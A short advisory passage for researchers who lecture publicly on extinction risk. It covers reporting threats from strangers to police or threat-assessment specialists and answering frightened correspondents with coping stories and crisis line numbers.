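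**Researchers should report threats and help people in despair.** Those who speak publicly will hear from frightened strangers. Attackers often tell someone beforehand, so a message that mentions a target, a weapon or a date should go to the police at once, and a vaguer threat to a threat-assessment specialist. It helps to save such messages and to decide in advance who will handle them, as forum moderators should. Most people who write will not be dangerous. Someone who cannot sleep because of a lecture on extinction needs a reply, perhaps with a story from a person who has coped with the same fear, and a crisis line number if they talk of harming themselves. A researcher who has no time to answer can put such a story and the number on the page where the warning appears.
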